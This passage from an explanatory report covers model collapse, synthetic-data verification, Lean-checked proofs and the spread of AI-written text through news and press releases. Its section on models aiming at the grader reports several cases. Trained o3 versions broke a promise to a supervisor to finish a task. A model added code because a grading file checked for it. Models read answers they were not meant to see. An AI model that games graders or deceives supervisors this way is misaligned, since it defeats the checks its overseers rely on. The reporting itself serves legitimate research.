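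Large developers tend to add to their old training data rather than replace it entirely. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) examined the published training data of three model families, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Microsoft's Phi. Where developers disclosed their sources, they had often reused earlier datasets and added new ones. The Llama training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first version to 15 trillion for the third. Vu and colleagues think it is most realistic to assume that developers accumulate data and then train on a selection of it, because they can't afford to use everything.

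Replacing the original data with model output is more plausible in a smaller organisation. If the ministry deletes residents' replies once a consultation closes, then retrains its summariser only on last year's summaries, it repeats the 2024 experiment.

### How much fresh data is enough

Most of the remedies in Xie and Hu (2026), *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, keep real data in the training set or filter synthetic data out. Developers can add real examples in each round of training, keep the share of real data high, or use watermarks to find and remove synthetic text. Other remedies change how models generate the synthetic data or limit how closely the next model fits it.

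Removing synthetic text would be simple if developers could always recognise it. Turgeman and Tirer studied what happens when they can't. In their version of the bell-curve example, each new batch mixes real and synthetic values without labels, and the whole batch joins everything collected earlier. The estimates approach the true values exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

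Here $\alpha_t$ is the synthetic share of the batch in round t, $n_t$ is the batch's size, and $N_{t+1}$ is the size of the whole pool after the batch is added. Each term is therefore the fraction of the pool that is new real data. If the sum of these fractions grows without limit, the error goes to zero.

Any fixed share of real data meets this condition, even 1%. If batches are equal in size, the real share can even fall towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough. A share of 1/ln(t + 2) meets the condition, but 1/√t falls too fast. With no new real data, the squared error of the average stays between one and two times its first-round value.

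The guarantee concerns the long run, and getting there can take an impractical amount of data. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, just as with purely real data. At 90% synthetic, it takes 32 times as much data, and at 99%, about $10^{15}$ times. At 90%, the error also rises by a quarter before it starts to fall.

If AI writes a third to a half of new English-language web pages, its share is at or below the 50% threshold. That is mildly reassuring, but a bell curve is a very crude model of language, and AI's share of web pages may differ from its share of training tokens.

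Turgeman and Tirer also trained diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Whenever the training data included new real images, every later model beat the first. But when the share of synthetic images was high, improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) suggests a reason. It analysed training sets in which a fixed share f was fresh real data and the rest came from the latest model. It found that fresh data gradually dilutes old errors, so that an error from m rounds ago counts for only $(1-f)^{2m}$ of its original size. After five rounds, 35% of an error remains if 10% of the data is fresh, and 0.1% remains if half is. In a test with artificial data over 20 rounds, the generated points scattered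 badly with 10% fresh data, spread moderately with 50% and stayed in place with 90%.

Old errors fade, but each round can add a new one of the same kind. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), the same three researchers prove that this happens even if a diffusion model learns its data perfectly. The process that removes noise stops slightly early to avoid numerical problems, which leaves a little noise in the output. The next model learns this noise as part of the data and adds its own. With a fixed share of fresh data, the models settle on a blurred version of the original, in which fine detail has faded more than broad structure. Repeated training spreads the data out here, whereas it narrowed the bell curve. Stopping the noise removal a little later in each generation would prevent the blur from building up.

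These results don't contradict those of Turgeman and Tirer, because the errors are of different kinds. Random sampling errors point in different directions and average out as data accumulates, but errors that always go the same way don't. Language models make many errors that go the same way, such as dropping hedges whenever they shorten a text. The finding that any fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse is therefore probably too optimistic for text. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) also argues, on different mathematical grounds, that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

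### Predicting the loss of a rare group

A developer who wants to protect a rare group could train many generations of models to see what happens to it, but that is expensive. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, forecast the outcome from single rounds of training. They calculated exactly how the number of rare examples varies by chance from one training set to the next, measured how a model responds to different numbers of rare examples, and combined the two.

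In one test, Zhang and colleagues used training sets of 128 examples, of which 40 were new real ones, and added random noise to the synthetic examples. The rare group made up 5% of the real data. The researchers forecast a 25.6% chance that, after six rounds, the most typical members of the rare group would have fallen below half their original share. The observed figure was 26.4%. For nine of the ten kinds of model they tried, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, whose behaviour kept changing from round to round, it was 16.4 points.

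The study also shows that counting the images in a category can mislead. In a test with small pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise had caused the classifier to label images of other items as bags, and had made the typical bags less typical.

Similarly, if the ministry monitored only the number of replies about "healthcare", the total might hold steady while the dialysis cases disappeared. The forecasting method would help only if someone had already identified dialysis patients as a group to watch.

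### Training on other models' output

In most studies of collapse, a model trains on its own output, but the web contains text from many models, so Vu and colleagues had models learn from each other. In one experiment, two copies of a small Llama model started with the same collection of books. One copy also had science questions, and the other had school mathematics problems. In each round, both models wrote new text, then trained on a mixture of that text and their original data.

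The table shows prediction loss (lower is better) before and after eight rounds with the largest model used, which had three billion weights.

| Share of synthetic text | Maths model on maths | Science model on maths | Maths model on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 2.1 | 3.5 → 3.8 |
| Half | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 1.2 | 3.5 → 2.6 |
| All | 1.0 → 1.3 | 1.8 → 1.3 | 3.5 → 2.7 |

When half the training text was synthetic and half was real, each model got much better at the other's subject and little or no worse at its own. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because each model's output carried information from real data that the other had never seen. When all the training text was synthetic, the models still improved on the other's subject but got worse at their own.

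The models' answers also became more alike. In 15-round runs where half the text was synthetic, the similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Without synthetic text, it fell slightly to 0.70. Vu and colleagues did not measure whether the models also came to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes would make one model less useful for checking another.

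The experiment's conditions favour synthetic text because each model's output added useful information. Two models first trained on nearly the same web data gain less from each other's output, and the large developers' training sets overlap heavily. GPT, Llama and Phi all used parts of Common Crawl.

### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

A model's output can also change another model in ways that nobody can see in the text. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In Xie and Hu's summary of the experiment, the researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate data unrelated to owls. They then trained a "student" copy of the same base model on that data. The student came to prefer owls too, even after the researchers filtered the data to keep only properly formatted examples. Traits also passed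 through computer code and written-out reasoning.

The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests how it works. The change in weights that makes the teacher prefer owls also slightly alters the rest of its output. A student with the same starting weights can most easily imitate those alterations by changing its own weights in a similar way, which also gives it the preference. In a student with different starting weights, the same alterations are not linked to a preference for owls.

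A filter that looks for mentions of owls therefore finds nothing. This matters most when a company trains a new version of a model on text from an earlier version with the same base. Xie and Hu point out that subliminal learning, unlike model collapse, takes only one round and need not make the student less capable. Whether a trait survives several rounds is still unknown.

Even training data that passes a safety screen can make a model misaligned, meaning that the model behaves in ways its developers did not want. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found this with a small model in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

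### Synthetic data in frontier training

Developers of the most capable models publish little about their training data. Vu and colleagues found that reports on models released after 2023 generally leave out the details, perhaps because of copyright lawsuits. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model, but for Llama 4 it mentioned only public data, licensed data and information from its own products. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no information about the data.

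Some developers use synthetic data on purpose, as Microsoft did with its Phi models. The company trained Phi-1.5 on synthetic "textbook" material, along with code and questions from programmers' forums, and added filtered web pages for Phi-2. It also used synthetic data to fill gaps in a later Phi model's mathematical reasoning. But Phi models are small, and the share of synthetic data in the leading models of late 2026 is not public.

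Those models are plainly better than their predecessors despite all the synthetic text now online. Any explanation is partly guesswork without the training records, but the research suggests several likely reasons. Developers can keep their old data, and web archives from before ChatGPT still exist. People also still write a large share of new pages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes keeping human data in the training mixture as the standard protection, and adds that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than using many.

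Developers can also generate many answers and keep only the good ones, using proof checkers or software tests where these exist. This selection adds information that the model's output alone did not contain, and so does a person's choice between two answers. A chain of bell curves, each fitted to every value drawn from the one before, has no such selection step.

Frontier models have kept improving, which rules out collapse in the sense of general failure. This is much weaker evidence against the loss of rare cases, because a model can improve on tests of mathematics, coding and common knowledge while getting worse at handling a minor dialect or an unusual medical situation. To check for this, developers would need to test each generation on rare material chosen in advance, and outsiders would need to know far more about the training data than companies now disclose.

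The ministry's summariser would be at greater risk than a frontier model if it learned only from its own summaries. It would have one source, no fresh human writing and probably no reliable way to reject bad summaries automatically. Keeping the original replies and some summaries written by officials would be an easy precaution. In the 2024 experiment, keeping a tenth of the original data prevented most of the damage, but the experiment measured average performance, not whether the model retained the rarest cases.

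## Technical tasks where an outside check makes recursion acceptable

Some technical tasks, unlike the ministry's summarising, have a reliable automatic way to reject bad output. A proof checker rejects a proof with a gap, and a test rejects a program that gives the wrong answer. Both are outside checks, meaning their results don't depend on a language model's output about whether the work is correct. With a strong enough check, a model can build on its own output thousands of times before a person reads any of it.

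### What a check adds

The data-processing inequality holds only if each step in a chain gets information solely from the step before it. An outside check can add new information because its result depends on something the chain doesn't contain, such as the rules of logic or what a program does when it runs.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are right, and a check accepts 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted outputs that are right is then

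$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.95}{0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.57}{0.59} \approx 0.97$$

If the check accepts 40% of the wrong outputs, the share of accepted outputs that are right drops to 78% (0.57/0.73). The strict check provides 0.69 bits of mutual information about whether an output is right, and the loose one provides 0.28.

Whether a check is good enough also depends on how often the model is right. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved 372 of about 4,000 open mathematics problems (roughly 9%), some only in part. If the model had submitted one proof per problem to a check with the strict error rates above, a third of the accepted proofs would have been wrong, so hard problems need a check that accepts almost no wrong proofs.

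### Training on checked output

The same arithmetic explains why developers can train models on synthetic data that has passed a check. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed an idealised case with two possible answers to each question and unlimited data. One model writes the answers and is wrong with probability p. A verifier, which can be any person or program that accepts or rejects answers, keeps a fraction φ of the right ones and ψ of the wrong ones. A second model then trains on what remains. It ends up perfectly accurate if p is below

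$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and gets everything wrong if p is above it. The threshold is simply the point at which half of the accepted answers are wrong. It is 0.95 for the strict check in the example and 0.70 for the loose one, so a model that is wrong 40% of the time is below both. In theory, even the loose check is good enough, although it leaves 22% of the training answers wrong. Real errors are less convenient, because they cluster. If most of the accepted answers to one kind of question are wrong, the next model will probably learn the wrong answer to that kind of question.

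Feng and colleagues also tried this on a calculation, finding the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix (numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space). A small model trained on 200,000 examples was right to within 1% on 20.2% of problems. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the model's own probabilities were a poor way to find it, since the most probable candidate was right only 19.2% of the time.

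A new model trained on 10 million of the first model's unchecked answers performed worse than the first. When software kept only the answers that an exact calculation confirmed, accuracy nearly doubled. The check did not have to be perfect, because with 10 million examples the new model outperformed the first once the check rejected a little under half of the wrong answers.

Using a stronger model as the verifier was less successful. Llama-3 wrote better news summaries than Llama-2, but when Feng and colleagues used it to select from Llama-2's summaries, training on the selection worked about as well as training on a random one. Llama-2's own selections worked better, probably because they tended to be easy to learn from.

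Those experiments covered a single round of training. Over many rounds, an imperfect verifier causes a different problem, which Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out for linear regression. Call the model's estimate after k rounds $\theta_k$ and the value at the centre of the verifier's beliefs $\theta_c$. Apart from sampling noise,

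$$\|\theta_k - \theta_c\| \leq \rho^k\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_c\|$$

for some ρ between 0 and 1. So the estimate moves towards whatever the verifier believes, and the influence of the original data fades. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 11, the model starts at 7, and each round halves the distance to 11. The estimates are then 7, 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. After two rounds the model is exactly right, and after that the verifier pulls it away from the truth. Someone who stopped the experiment at the second round would conclude that the method works perfectly.

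The gains lasted longer with pictures of handwritten digits. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 real pictures, then ran 40 rounds in which a verifier kept the most realistic tenth of the generator's new pictures for further training. The best score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Without the verifier, quality got much worse. But the verifier had learned from all 60,000 pictures, so its selections passed on information from real data. Verifiers trained on fewer pictures helped less, and some made the generator worse.

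Even the good verifier rejected unusual digits more often than ordinary ones. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, a 2026 paper, finds that a verifier with a narrow view of the data can cause collapse by removing the variety that later rounds need. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) makes the general point that, with checking, output collapses toward the verifier's biases instead of the model's. The advantage is that developers can measure how inaccurate a verifier is by testing it on difficult cases kept out of training.

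### Proofs

Mathematics has the strongest checks. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its core program accepts a proof, however persuasive it is, only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the definitions and theorems the program has already accepted.

An outside check on each step allows very long chains of model output. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote a complete proof in Lean. The proof came to 13 million lines and included 29,500 intermediate theorems, many of which rest on others that Claude had also written. If the theorems had gone unchecked and each had a 99.99% chance of being right, independently of the rest, the chance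 that all of them were right would have been about 5%.

Models have also proved results that no person had. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that on 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and that the company had a Lean version of the proof the next day.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. Both take a square table of numbers, multiply together one number from each row and column, and add up the products for every way of choosing them. The only difference is that the determinant gives some of the products a minus sign. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but the new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows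 faster than any fixed power of the table's size n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound as $e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for some constant c, and OpenAI's as the same expression with 5/4 in place of 4/3. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026) counts 73,000 and 440,000 lines in the versions written for the proof checker Lean.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, considers such proofs more certain than an ordinary journal paper. But a theorem can be proved this way without anyone understanding why it is true. Aaronson (2026) noted in *Shtetl-Optimized* that when OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. That is acceptable if the next step only needs the theorem to be true, but mathematicians who want the idea behind it still have to read the proof.

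Somebody also has to read the theorem's statement in Lean to check that it is the intended one. People or models may write it incorrectly, and Lean would then verify a different theorem from the one they meant. Lean's core program has had a bug that could have let it accept an invalid proof, but Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers incorrectly written theorems a bigger problem.

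Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but allow a, b and c to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well formed but would reject any attempt to prove it. A statement that is too easy to prove is a more dangerous mistake. For example, any claim about every positive number smaller than zero is true, because no such numbers exist, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

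The mismatch can also be harmless until someone misreads it. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. In one case, the paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, while the Lean code covers only a corollary. A pipeline that marked every paper with a Lean file as "verified" would have mislabeled about one in eight of these papers.

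Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, but not always. In Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions behind the statement take up around 5,600 lines, according to Xena.

### Code, games and simulations

Programs have a weaker check, because tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Suppose a model writes software that finds the next bus after a given time, and it passes tests for 09:00, 14:00 and 18:30. For a search at 23:50, when the next bus leaves at 00:10, the software reports that there isn't one, because 00:10 is a smaller number than 23:50. If another model then builds a journey planner on this software, the planner will have the same fault.

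In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested what happens when code models train repeatedly on their own programs. In each round, a model wrote a pool of programs and then trained on 5,000 of them. Some runs had no review. Others selected programs using fixed outside checks, such as whether a program compiles (translates into a form the computer can run) and whether it follows quality rules. In the rest, the model reviewed its own work.

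Every version ended up worse than the model it started from. With the outside checks, programs continued to run and the decline was sometimes smaller, but the models still got worse at solving the tasks, as one would expect from checks that mainly test whether a program is well formed. Self-review sometimes seemed to work well early on but then stopped filtering. In the clearest case, the model rated its programs higher and higher while fewer of them were correct.

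The models were fairly small, and the main one, SantaCoder, is now old. A newer model with thorough tests might well have improved. Still, the experiment shows that an outside check protects only the property it tests. Song and colleagues also point out that AI tools already write code faster than people can review it, which gives companies a reason to have a model review it too.

Games are a clearer case because the rules decide who won. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. All its training data was its own output, but the result of each game provided an outside check.

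A model can still score well by learning the wrong behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing model that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned the reward, two behaviors that looked the same in training. A simulator may also differ from the real world. For example, a bridge designed by a model can stand up in a simulation that leaves out wind but fail once it is built.

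### Conversions and logs

Checks on format conversion, such as turning a spreadsheet into database records, cover only part of the job. Software can confirm that 4,000 rows went in and 4,000 came out, that the totals match and that every field has the right type. It can also convert the result back and compare it with the original, as Laban and colleagues did with documents.

Converting data back to its original format doesn't reveal any misunderstanding that works the same way in both directions. If a model reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April when the writer meant 4 March, it stores the wrong date, but the reverse conversion restores the original text exactly, so the check finds no error. Someone has to write down which date format the spreadsheet uses.

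Log triage, which means sorting records of software activity to find the few that need attention, is harder to check. When a model flags an entry, a program can confirm that the entry exists, and an engineer can investigate it. But nobody looks at the entries the model dismisses, so if it misses a break-in, there is no sign of the error.

Checking a random sample of dismissed entries helps a little. If an engineer reads 300 of them and finds nothing serious, the true rate of serious entries is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). But a rate just below 1% would still leave almost 10,000 serious entries among a million dismissed ones. Planting known attacks in the logs tests the model more directly, but only for the kinds of attack that someone thought to include.

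### When a model aims at the grader

The errors discussed so far have been ordinary mistakes. Reinforcement learning can produce errors shaped to pass the check. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that random mistakes by the grader mainly slow learning down, as long as the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a test that deliberately added errors to the grading of programs. A model trained with a grader that wrongly rejected 5% of correct programs and wrongly accepted 5% of faulty ones reached a best average score of 0.892 on the real tests. Raising the share of faulty programs accepted to 40% lowered this only to 0.887. When the grader misjudged half of the correct programs and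 half of the faulty ones, which makes its verdict worthless, the best score was 0.781. Most settings were run only once, so the small differences mean little.

Real graders repeat the same mistakes, and training can exploit them. If the tests for a bus timetable program never include a trip after midnight, programs that get those trips wrong can still pass. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when a model's score can rise while its answers get worse, and shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to reveal the errors a grader accepts. Separate audits can supply the missing information. In the paper's experiments, auditing only part of the output reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

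A model can also learn to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. To test for this, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty; in the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

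| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. These figures describe intermediate versions, not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also give examples from other models and from the same run. In one, a model found a grading file and added unrelated code because the file checked for it. Developers have also recorded models reading answers they were not supposed to see.

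A partial check becomes less useful if a model learns which wrong outputs pass it. In the first example, the check passed 95% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones, but the 5% was a rate for ordinary mistakes. As the model learns, that rate can rise towards 95%. At that point the check no longer helps, because 60% of outputs are right both before and after it. Lean is much less exposed to this problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what the model was aiming for. But if nobody reads the theorem statement, a model could still prove an easier theorem than the intended one.

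### Conditions for acceptable recursion

These cases suggest four conditions under which a pipeline can reasonably run without human interpretation between its steps.

An outside check works only if a correct answer exists and people agree on what counts as correct. Otherwise, the rates at which the check accepts right and wrong outputs have no meaning. Yi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their theory, which assumes a single true value that natural language may not have.

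The check has to run on every pass. A single check at the end of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could have shown that something was wrong, but the error might have been in any of 29,500 theorems. Late checks can also work less well. In the financial pipeline, figures became harder to match once a model had used them in calculations. In repeated training, the check must also stay fixed while the model changes. Song and colleagues' self-reviewing models failed partly because the reviewer got worse along with the writer.

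Errors have to be reversible before anyone relies on the output, because even the strict check in the first example misses some. Mathematics meets this condition well. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three of its October proofs and repaired 14 others within days, and no one had relied on them to build anything. A company can often undo a faulty change to a website too, but it can't undo a wrong dose from a medical pump.

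Finally, a person needs to interpret the specification, which is the statement, test or rule that the check enforces. It is often the only part of the work short enough to read in full. Reading it also makes somebody responsible for the result. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, staff who helped put AI-generated proofs into Lean take responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

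### Safety instructions and meeting summaries

Software can't reliably check whether a machine translation of safety instructions preserves their meaning, even though that meaning is well defined and engineers have usually read the original closely. If the instruction is "Do not open the valve until the pressure is below 2 bar", software can check that the number, the unit and the warning symbol are still there, but it may miss a change in the meaning of "until". In the Thai translation chain, the sum of 50,000 stayed the same while the fine became compensation. Translating the text back with another model doesn't solve this, because the second model may share the error or correct it without flagging it. The mistake also can't be undone once a worker has opened the valve.

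So a recursive pipeline is not acceptable for free translation of such instructions, although it can produce drafts for someone who reads both languages. A manufacturer can instead have people translate and approve a fixed set of sentences, and let the model choose only from that set. Software can then confirm that the translated manual uses the approved counterpart of each original sentence. An engineer would still have to check the original, because the model could choose the wrong instruction when writing it.

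Meeting summaries, by contrast, have no single correct version, and checks cover only parts of them. Software can match names, dates and recorded votes against the transcript and confirm that quotations appear in it word for word, but it can't determine whether the summary leaves out the most important objection.

Mistakes in a meeting summary are often easy to undo, though. If it goes only to the people who attended, and they read it while they still remember the meeting, they can correct it before anyone acts on it. The chain ends there because people, not another model, interpret the summary. But if office software passes the summary straight to an email-drafting tool, and the email goes to a contractor who wasn't at the meeting, the only remaining checks are those on names, dates and quotations.

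## Recursion in news, official statements and answers to the public

A press release is like the email to the contractor, except that thousands of people may read it and few of them know what happened at the meeting. In the ministry's case, a model drafts the release, a news site's model shortens it into an article, and an AI search tool condenses the article into two sentences for a resident, who posts them on a local forum. A year later, the press office asks its model for background on rural buses, and the model finds the post. Researchers have measured the first three steps, mostly one at a time.

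### Press releases and news articles

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of text that language models had written or substantially changed in 537,413 corporate press releases and 15,919 United Nations releases, most of them from UN country teams. On the distribution service Newswire, the share reached 24.3% in December 2023 and was 23.8% in September 2024. On PRNewswire, which generally serves larger companies, it levelled off at about 16%. The UN's share rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024, and was about 20% for teams in Latin America and the Caribbean.

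The method estimates the share of model-written text in a whole collection, so it can't identify which releases a model wrote. It also estimated a share of 2% to 3% for corporate releases from before ChatGPT, so the UN's first figure may consist entirely of false positives. The method doesn't distinguish between a draft that a model wrote and a press officer's finished draft that a model polished.

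Growth slowed after 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest this may be because most people who wanted to use these tools already did, or because newer models' text was harder to detect. Their data end in September 2024, and official use has probably grown since. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of AI text on .gov pages more than doubled between early 2024 and 2026.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 online articles that 1,500 newspapers published in the summer of 2025. The detector Pangram classified about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher rates at small local papers and in subjects such as weather and technology. Opinion pieces in the *Washington Post*, *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as news articles in the same papers. Prominent public figures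 signed many of those pieces, so some are also public statements.

The flagged articles were also 8.2 times as likely to contain hallucinated claims. AI use may not account for the whole difference, because the small papers that use the most AI probably also have the fewest editors to catch mistakes.

### AI assistants answering questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, is the largest test of AI assistants on news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They also found sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

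The 45% is the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind, though people often quote it as the rate of false answers. DW, one of the participating broadcasters, states on its page *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that assistants "misrepresent news content in 45% of cases". Only 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, so at least 25% had a significant problem of some other kind, such as a missing or wrong source.

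These results are more than a year old, and the assistants have changed a great deal since then. The EBU was still citing them in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The EBU and BBC had already seen improvement since an earlier BBC test, though the two tests differed in design and can't be compared directly.

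Chatbots did better in a newer test. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. Each question drew on a false story spread by China, Iran or Russia. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught the falsehood in the question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", which was about a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and people see those without choosing to ask a chatbot.

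This test measured resistance to propaganda, and fact-checkers had presumably already published rebuttals that the chatbots could find. There would be no such rebuttals to help a chatbot answer a question about last night's council meeting. Chatbots also still use dubious sources. A few weeks later, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) covered a study by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders.

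### Separate links and joined loops

The table sets out what these studies measured at each step and what they leave open.

| Step | Measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps draft the statement | 14% to 24% of press release text in late 2024 (Liang and colleagues) | How carefully anyone read the draft |
| A model helps write the news article | 9% of US newspaper articles in summer 2025 | How many of these articles reused a machine-written release |
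| An assistant answers a question | Significant problems in 45% of answers in 2025 (EBU) | How many answers drew on machine-written articles |
| The answer enters the next draft | – | How often this happens |

If models wrote 24% of the text in press releases and 9% of news articles, then roughly 2% of articles based on a release would have passed through two models. This estimate is rough because it combines a share of text with a share of articles and assumes that the two are independent. Small local papers use AI more than others and probably also rely more on press releases, so the true figure could be well above 2%. It could also be lower if editors rewrite most releases themselves.

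Outside the laboratory, the clearest case of text passing between models without human interpretation is Grokipedia, whose machine-written entries chatbots cite in their answers. The false report of a Google "Perspectives" update probably spread in a similar way, but nobody traced the copies. In the Fudan experiment, researchers edited ChatGPT's articles before publishing them, so people read the text before the second model did. None of these cases shows an official statement passing from one model's draft into another model's answer and then into a new draft. Each step does happen, and it would be surprising if they never happened in sequence, but how often they do is unknown.

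People can also pass on a model's answer in their own words. Druck and Smith give the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article themselves. A writer who thinks about each film and drops some has interpreted the list, but if the writer only rephrases it, the model's choices reach the web in human prose that an AI-text detector would not flag.

### How a percentage changed on its way to the news

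A recent case shows how an error can travel from a research paper to the public. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared the range of claims that people get from language models and from Google. They put 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics to 27 models, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then measured diversity as

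$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of claims with meaning i. If four claims appear equally often, D is 4. If one of them makes up 70% and the others 10% each, D falls to about 2.6, because someone reading a few answers would mostly see the same claim.

GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621, and the top Google results averaged 3,110. Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 15.7% less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) confused the two percentages, stating that GPT-5 gives "at least 18.7 per cent less varied information than Google". The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Ensidig brug af chatbots kan resultere i videnskollaps* (2026) gave the figure as "just under a fifth" less. Within a week, the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал's *Штучний інтелект звужує кругозір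 людства і загрожує глобальним колапсом знань* gave it as almost 19% less.

The framing changed much more than the number. Wright and colleagues found that the diversity of models' answers had risen substantially over three years, and called this a positive counter to recent pessimism. The headline of Cawley's (2026) article on the technology site TechRadar begins *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* and goes on to warn of a "vicious cycle" that could cause global knowledge collapse. The experiment compared models' answers with search results and never fed the answers back in, so it didn't test any such cycle.

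There is no sign that a model caused the error, and people have long confused "more than" and "less than" percentages. A fair test of how models relay information should therefore compare them with people, who also lose caveats and repeat mistakes. The difference of three percentage points hardly matters here, and anyone could have caught it by dividing two published numbers. But most public statements don't include the numbers needed to check them.

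### Why public statements lack an outside check

Suppose the ministry's release says "We expect to keep late buses in most districts", and a summary says "The ministry will keep late buses in most districts". The summary has turned an expectation into a promise, and residents may plan hospital appointments around it. Software that only checks whether the summary still mentions the ministry, the buses and "most districts" would miss the change.

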